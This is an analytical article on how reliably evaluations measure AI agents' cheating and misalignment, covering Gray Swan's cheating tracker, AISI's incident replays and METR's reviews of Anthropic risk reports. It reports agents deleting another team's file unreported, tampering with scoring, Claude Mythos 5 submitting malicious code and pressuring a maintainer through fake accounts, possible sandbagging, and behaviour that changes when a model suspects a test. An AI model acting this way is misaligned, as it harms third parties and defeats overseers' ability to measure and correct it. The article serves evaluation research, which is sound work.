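Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, ranks 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The models work as agents, carrying out each task by themselves with software tools. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

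A person doesn't need to match the agent's skill to see that the file is gone and that there is no report. This kind of cheating is therefore a good thing for a weaker judge to check for, as long as whoever wrote the scenario anticipated the boundary.

For each of 25 scenarios, Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated, then averages the 25 shares. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest average, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 62.8%.

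To find out how many runs it takes to separate two such rates, p₁ and p₂, we can use a formula like the one for taste panels:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 replaces 1.645 because either model could be the worse one. For Astra and Fable, 80% power requires 7.85 × (0.0079 + 0.0393)/0.033², or about 340, independent runs per model. In that many runs, Astra would cheat about three times and Fable about 14 times.

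| Models | Cheating rates | Independent runs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | about 16,400 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.8% and 4.1% | about 340 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1% and 8.0% | about 580 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.9% and 62.8% | about 270 |

According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs. Some scenarios probably have more than one variant, because 125 runs can't produce a cheating rate of 4.1%. Five cheating runs would give 4.0%, and six would give 4.8%.

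Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence about a model's disposition. They measure precisely how the model behaves in that scenario, but are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in others. Suppose one model always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, while another cheats in 4% of runs whatever the scenario. Both score 4%, however many times the test is repeated. But if the first model cheats in one scenario in 25 generally, a new set of 25 would have a 36% chance of including none in which it cheats.

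The formula for panels of judges who share errors also applies here. If each of 25 scenarios has m runs, and the correlation between two runs of the same scenario is r, the runs are worth

25m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. However large m becomes, this never exceeds 25/r. Reaching 340 takes 14 runs per scenario if r is 0 and about 40 if r is 0.05. If r is above 0.074, no number of repetitions is enough, and Gray Swan would have to write more scenarios.

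For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, Faisal reports an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is the usual 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. If two models' true rates were 0.8% and 4.1%, a test with 140 such runs per model would detect the difference only about 43% of the time. Comparing the models scenario by scenario could detect it somewhat more often, because they all faced the same 25 scenarios.

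The large differences are much more reliable. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% would be more than five times its standard error even if each scenario counted as a single run. Gray Swan can therefore distinguish models that cheat often from those that rarely do, but the order of the models near the top is uncertain.

### Cheating that the scorer misses

Scoring mistakes matter most when cheating is rare. A scorer that wrongly flags one honest run in 125 would give a model that never cheats a cheating rate of 0.8%. Missed cheating can also distort or even reverse a ranking. Suppose two models both cheat in 5% of runs, and the scorer catches 80% of one model's cheating but only 20% of the other's. The first will score 4% and the second 1%, only because the second model's cheating is harder to detect.

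Other evaluators have tried to measure such mistakes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a language model that reads the full record of each run, including the agent's written reasoning, and marks where the agent cheated. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its own tool found, which removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the tool missed.

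Audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, have reported very different rates of cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of successes. It cites two earlier audits, one that found cheating in 0.3% of all records and another that found it in 3.4% of successful ones. The three audits covered different models and did not all count the same kind of record, so their rates mean little without the methods behind them, and the differences don't show that the earlier auditors overlooked most of the cheating.

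Kouremetis also found that instructions against cheating cut the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although the rate rose for four of the 22 models. Each model attempted each task only once under each of three sets of instructions, and there were only 23 tasks, so chance could explain some of these increases. The average drop matters for Gray Swan's ranking because a model's rate depends partly on what its instructions rule out.

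Evaluators can get a reference answer by planting an opportunity to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into coding tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent used them. Unlike planting a behavior, this leaves the model unchanged. But the program detects only the planted shortcuts, so it may miss an agent that invents another way to cheat.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether an action counted as cheating was a reasonable reading of an unclear request. Faisal reports that the company funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to AI developers. Gray Swan's access is also limited, since the tracker covers released models and not the stronger ones developers use internally.

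### Replaying an attack

AISI studied a much more serious kind of misbehavior after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026, the institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents came from seven models and had internet access, and that the filters against misuse were off. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute concluded that no harm resulted.

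Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, which agents took in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. This is strong evidence of what Mythos 5 can do in this situation but weaker evidence of how often it would do so, because several of the 17 actions may belong to a single run, in which the first could have led to the rest.

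An earlier test by the institute gave no warning of this kind of behavior, but it was designed to detect sabotage of safety research and provides little evidence about attacks on outsiders. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four frontier models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and confirmed no cases of sabotage. Finding no cases in n independent runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, so even 300 clean runs would not rule out sabotage in one run out of 100.

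By replaying the July scenario, the institute could measure how often different models attack and change one detail at a time. It published the results in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often wrote that they were being tested.

Either finding would be fairly easy to interpret alone. Together they leave open whether the newer models are less inclined to attack or just better at recognizing a test. Let t be the share of runs in which a model believes it is in a test, a the rate at which it attacks when it believes this, and b the rate at which it attacks otherwise. The evaluator observes

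attack rate = t·a + (1 − t)·b.

The next table uses invented numbers for an older model and two possible newer ones.

| | Believes it is in a test | Attacks if so | Attacks if not | Observed attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| Newer model, same disposition | 80% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Newer model, improved disposition | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The observed rate falls from 50% to 20% in both cases. In real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, one of the newer models would attack three times as often as the other.

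An evaluator might compare only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test. This works if models always mention their suspicions, because the silent runs would then show attack rates of 60% and 20%. But if models mention only half of their suspicions, the newer model with the unchanged disposition would be silent in 60% of its runs and attack in 27% of those. The older model would attack in 54% of its silent runs, so the unchanged disposition would again look like an improvement.

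Silent runs may also differ in other ways. A model that reasons at length has more chances both to notice that something looks artificial and to reconsider an attack.

In some replays, the institute told the model that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the challenge. This did not lower the attack rate, although when the institute asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. The result makes it less likely that the model attacked only because it thought the target was part of an exercise. But the model may not have believed what it was told, since evaluators can write the same assurance into any test. The experiment also doesn't settle why newer models attacked less.

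A model that thinks it is being tested may look better or worse than it is. It may hold back because someone is watching, or attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude attacked real systems after being told, wrongly, that it was in a simulation without internet access. If the newer models in AISI's replays also attacked more freely because they thought nobody could get hurt, their observed attack rate would be too high, and the replays would understate how much their disposition had improved.

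A model is probably less likely to recognize a test made from everyday tasks than one a researcher invented, so tests that look more like ordinary work may reduce the problem. OpenAI ran a simulation for its model GPT-6 Astra based on more than 54,000 tasks its staff had given Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol, another OpenAI model. However, such tasks contain few temptations to do something terrible, and OpenAI still lists awareness of evaluation as a limit on how well its alignment results apply to other situations.

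AISI could clearly tell models apart by what they did in the replayed scenario. Its investigators could recognize an attack on a stranger without being better programmers than Mythos 5, and they controlled the test. But they could not hold the models' beliefs about the test constant. Running more replays would make the attack rates more precise, but it would not remove this limit, and all the data would still come from one scenario.

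### Reviewing a developer's own evidence

METR's task was less direct. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to July 15, including an unreleased one that it considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous rating was "very low", and Anthropic wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support that.

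METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20, 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

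These positions are compatible because a catastrophe of this kind requires several things at once:

risk = P(misaligned) × P(able to cause a catastrophe, if misaligned) × P(nobody stops it, if able).

If the second probability is 1%, the risk can't exceed 1%, even when the model is certainly misaligned and nobody is watching it. A reviewer who trusts this figure can accept a low estimate of the risk without knowing anything about the model's disposition.

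The argument gets weaker as models improve. If the second probability rises to 40%, the product of the other two must be no more than 2.5% to keep the risk at 1%. The conclusion would then depend almost entirely on evidence about alignment and safeguards, which METR found insufficient. The capability argument also needs some reason to think the models were using their full ability when they failed tests. A model that underperformed to appear harmless would have to hide its ability in daily work as well as in tests, which is harder but not impossible.

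METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If the methods often fail to distinguish higher risk from low risk, a rating of "low" provides little evidence, even when it is correct. Suppose they lead to a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is higher. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Someone who initially thought both were equally likely would be only 58% sure that the risk was low after reading the report.

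Access to examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information had mattered to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

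Even an unredacted report contains only what the developer has found. A reviewer can notice that an argument has a gap or that an example contradicts a claim, but can't evaluate an incident that no monitor recorded. METR was therefore much better placed to judge how well Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion than to judge the models themselves.

METR's verdicts on that evidence have varied. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear but asked for more analysis in places. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim about the risk of models automating research. METR evidently does not approve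 everything, but nobody can calculate its hit and false-alarm rates without a reference answer.

The reviews also influenced the reports. After METR read the February 11 version of the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a revised version on March 3, and METR reviewed that too. This makes the published report better, but it means the reviewer helps shape the work it is judging.

Part of Anthropic's case is that it looks for its own failures and publishes them. It raised its risk rating when it could have defended the old one. In the August report, it disclosed that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring, and that its training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading. Such grading can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering either problem.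 Anthropic also called Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

When Anthropic investigated the four other incidents, it searched a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. People could not have read that many transcripts, so using a model judge was the only practical way to review them. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude may also have been too lenient, as model judges tend to be with models that resemble them.

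### Auditors hired by the companies

More outsiders will soon see evidence of this kind. As Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They will also set up internal safety teams. The deadline implements a voluntary agreement they signed with President Trump in September.

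Auditors could learn much more than Gray Swan can if the companies let them test unreleased models and read the records of internal use. Those records could also help with the problem AISI faced, because auditors could compare how often a model crosses boundaries in tests and in comparable real tasks. If the rate is 1% in both, the model probably isn't behaving much better because it recognizes the tests. A rate of 5% in real tasks, against 1% in tests, would be a clear warning. The comparison requires real tasks with similar opportunities and incentives to cross boundaries, and monitoring good enough to detect when the model does so.

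Hiring an auditor does not guarantee this access, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.
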